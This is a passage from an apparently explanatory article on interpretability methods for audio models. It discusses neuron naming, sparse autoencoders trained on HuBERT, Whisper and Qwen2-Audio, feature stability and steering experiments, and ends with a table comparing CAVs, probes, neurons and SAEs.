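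Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports his further concern that explaining part of what a neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something quite different in combination with others.

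Much of this dispute is about how broad a name can be. "V shape" is a good name if plain drawings of V shapes excite the neuron and cats with round faces don't. But a sufficiently vague name will fit almost any group of examples. One check would be to give the people or models who name the neurons randomly chosen groups of clips. If they find a convincing common theme in most of those too, then finding one in a real neuron's clips is little evidence that the name is right.

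Other work on language models supports both sides to some extent. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks down the conditions that activate a neuron and can separate its distinct meanings, such as causal context and the use of prepositions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that feedforward neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as the learned directions that many researchers use instead.

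All of this evidence comes from image and language models. Audio networks could differ because sounds overlap and because a neuron may respond to a pattern lasting only a few hundredths of a second. Some audio results resemble Cammarata's example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A neuron that responds to both coughs and barks may detect a short, harsh burst of sound, which an analyst could test with synthetic bursts. Even if most audio neurons turn out to have one broad acoustic meaning like this, a CAV for "cough" will still be useful, because a neuron that detects harsh bursts won't separate coughs from barks.

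### Directions learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for better directions than the neurons' own axes without requiring labels. It converts an activation $a$ into a much longer list of numbers, $z$, and then tries to rebuild the activation from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat{a}$ as close to $a$ as possible, while the function $\sigma$ sets all but a few entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. In the example above, an SAE might learn the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). It would then describe the activation (3, 1) as 2 units of the first plus 1 unit of the second. A listener could discover that the two directions correspond to laughter and sirens.

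An analyst can use a feature's direction like a CAV, by taking its dot product with a gradient or adding it to an activation. But she doesn't choose what the feature represents, so she has to work that out afterwards, as she would with a neuron, and there may be no feature for the concept she wants to study.

### Stability and naming in HuBERT and Whisper

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each SAE had 6,144 features, eight times the layer's width, with about 50 active at any moment.

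To test stability, they trained a second SAE on the same activations from a different random starting point. Two features count as a match if they are active on mostly the same inputs, meaning that the number of inputs that activate both, divided by the number that activate either, exceeds a threshold. In HuBERT, this many of the 6,144 features had a match:

| Layer | Features with a match | Share |
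|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

The researchers conclude that over half of the features are consistent, but of these five layers, that is true only of the last two. An analyst who finds an interesting feature in layer 1 should expect it to be missing after another training run. Features also rarely carry over between networks, with at most 180 matching between HuBERT and Whisper at the layers compared.

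To name a feature, Aparin and colleagues joined the moments when it was active into two-second chunks, captioned these with a captioning model and used a language model to merge the captions. This produced names such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping" that weren't among the datasets' labels. The method worked badly for speech because the captioning model was trained mostly on music and environmental sounds. For example, a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" got the name "a man is speaking". Joining separate moments can also create rhythms and gaps that were not in the original recordings.

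Tests on labelled data also gave mixed results. One HuBERT feature detected whispering with an F1 of 0.6, and both networks had features for laughter, but the researchers found no reliable single feature for breathing or animal sounds. They also labelled features with phonemes and used these labels to identify the phoneme correctly in 92% of Whisper's frames and 89% of HuBERT's. This test is lenient, because a frame counts as correct if any of its active features has the right label, and dozens can be active at once. Testing the same features against randomly shuffled phonemes would show how often they match by chance.

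Concepts in these networks are usually spread over many features. For tasks with two classes, such as the speaker's gender, a classifier did nearly as well with 10 to 150 features as with all of them, but removing the information completely required deleting about 2,000. Deleting 1,152 features, or 19%, made the spoken letter "A" almost unrecognisable. Other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% were deleted, which suggests that some features are specific to "A", although the test used only five speakers. A CAV for "A" would combine the contributions of many such features in one direction, whereas studying a single feature would show only a small part of how the network represents "A".

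### Reducing false speech detections

Whisper sometimes transcribes speech that isn't there. Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier on SAE features to predict when Whisper would wrongly detect speech in other sounds, and took the 100 features with the largest weights. They then shifted each one by a fixed amount in the direction that makes a false detection less likely, and converted the result back into an activation.

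Averaged over three datasets without speech, the rate of false detections fell from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the shift nearly eliminated false detections but raised Whisper's word error rate to 98.4%. The researchers selected the 100 features using one of the three datasets, but false detections fell about as much on the other two, so the features didn't just fit that dataset.

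For comparison, shifting the activations directly along a single vector, without SAE features, reduced false detections to about 22% and gave a word error rate of 5.3%. The SAE did better at the settings tested, but the difference in error rates means that the two interventions weren't equally strong. A larger shift along the single vector might have closed some of the gap. The measure counts how often Whisper's internal estimate favours speech, which is only an indirect indication of how often it writes down words that nobody spoke.

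### Naming and steering in a model that answers questions

Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, applied SAEs to Qwen2-Audio at three layers of the language model that processes the sound and writes the answers. They rank clips for each feature by

$$r = \text{average activation} \times \text{share of time steps at which the feature is active}$$

A feature with activations of 2, 2, 2 and 2 scores 2. A feature with activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8 has the same average, 2, but scores only 0.5. The score therefore favours clips that show the feature throughout, which are easier to describe, and works against features for brief sounds such as a cough or a slammed door.

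The method keeps the 5,000 features whose top four clips resemble one another most, compared with their bottom four. A captioning model describes the top clips, and a language model names what the captions share. On everyday sounds, the concepts matched the dataset's labels with an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.42 when the researchers ranked clips by average activation alone. Expert listeners rated how well 50 of the names fitted the clips, and the average score was 4.29 out of 5.

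Names given to the layer's original axes in the same way scored only 2.13 out of 5, with an F1 of 0.08. The difference is large, but the axes belong to the residual stream, where no single axis has a special role. Neurons in the feedforward layers would be a fairer comparison, especially given what Arora and colleagues found in language models. The human ratings also cover features that the method had selected for having similar clips, so they don't describe a typical feature.

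The evidence from Faisal and colleagues that deeper layers have clearer features is uncertain because two of their tables conflict. One gives layers 5, 16 and 26 nearly equal scores for how similar the top clips are (9.17, 9.31 and 9.33). The other gives layers 5 and 16 much lower scores, and lists 9.17, 9.31 and 9.33 as the results for three sizes of SAE, all at layer 26. One of the tables is probably wrong. The paper also doesn't report whether the same features appear when the SAE is trained again.

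For steering, they set a feature related to an emotion or to gender to a higher value and had a language model judge whether Qwen2-Audio's answer changed to the target:

| Intended change | SAE feature | Original axis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to happy | 75% | 13% |
| Sad to happy | 68% | 8% |
| Happy to angry | 47% | 4% |
| Female to male | 61% | 9% |

These effects are strong, but the comparison doesn't include random SAE features. They would be a useful control because steering with different vectors can produce the same default outcome. In Moshi, for example, vectors for anger and surprise mostly made the voice sound happy. The researchers also don't report whether the model still answered other questions correctly. Aparin and colleagues found that steering too hard reduced this accuracy.

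SAEs don't always beat simpler methods. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models. Aparin and colleagues cite work in which SAE features had no advantage over linear probes on several classification tasks. Common summary measures can look good even for an SAE fitted to an untrained network, so the random-weights control used for probes is just as relevant to SAEs.

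A CAV is the more direct choice if an analyst already has good examples of a concept. An SAE is more useful when she doesn't know what to look for, or when she suspects that a CAV mixes several properties. In the second case, she can find the SAE features whose directions are most similar to the CAV and listen to the clips that activate them. If a vibrato CAV lies close to a feature for bowed strings, she has found the violin confound without having to guess it.

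### The four methods side by side

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Claim it can support | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV | Clips with and without the concept, plus a class score for TCAV | One direction, and for TCAV the share of a class's clips whose score rises along it | A small step in this direction raises or lowers the class score | Naming the direction after the concept when it partly represents a confound |
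| Probe | Labelled clips and a separate test set | Accuracy at predicting the label from a layer | The layer carries information that distinguishes the labels | Assuming that the network uses whatever the probe can detect |
| Single neuron | A varied collection of clips and a person or model to name them | A name for one axis, and the effect of silencing it | The neuron responds to the named sounds, and the output depends on it if silencing has a specific effect | Choosing a name that fits the most exciting clips but not the neuron's other responses |
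| SAE | Many unlabelled activations, a training run and a way to name features | Thousands of directions and a record of when each is active | A few of these directions are enough to rebuild each activation approximately, and some track recognisable sounds | Treating one feature as the whole concept, or as permanent when another training run may not find it |
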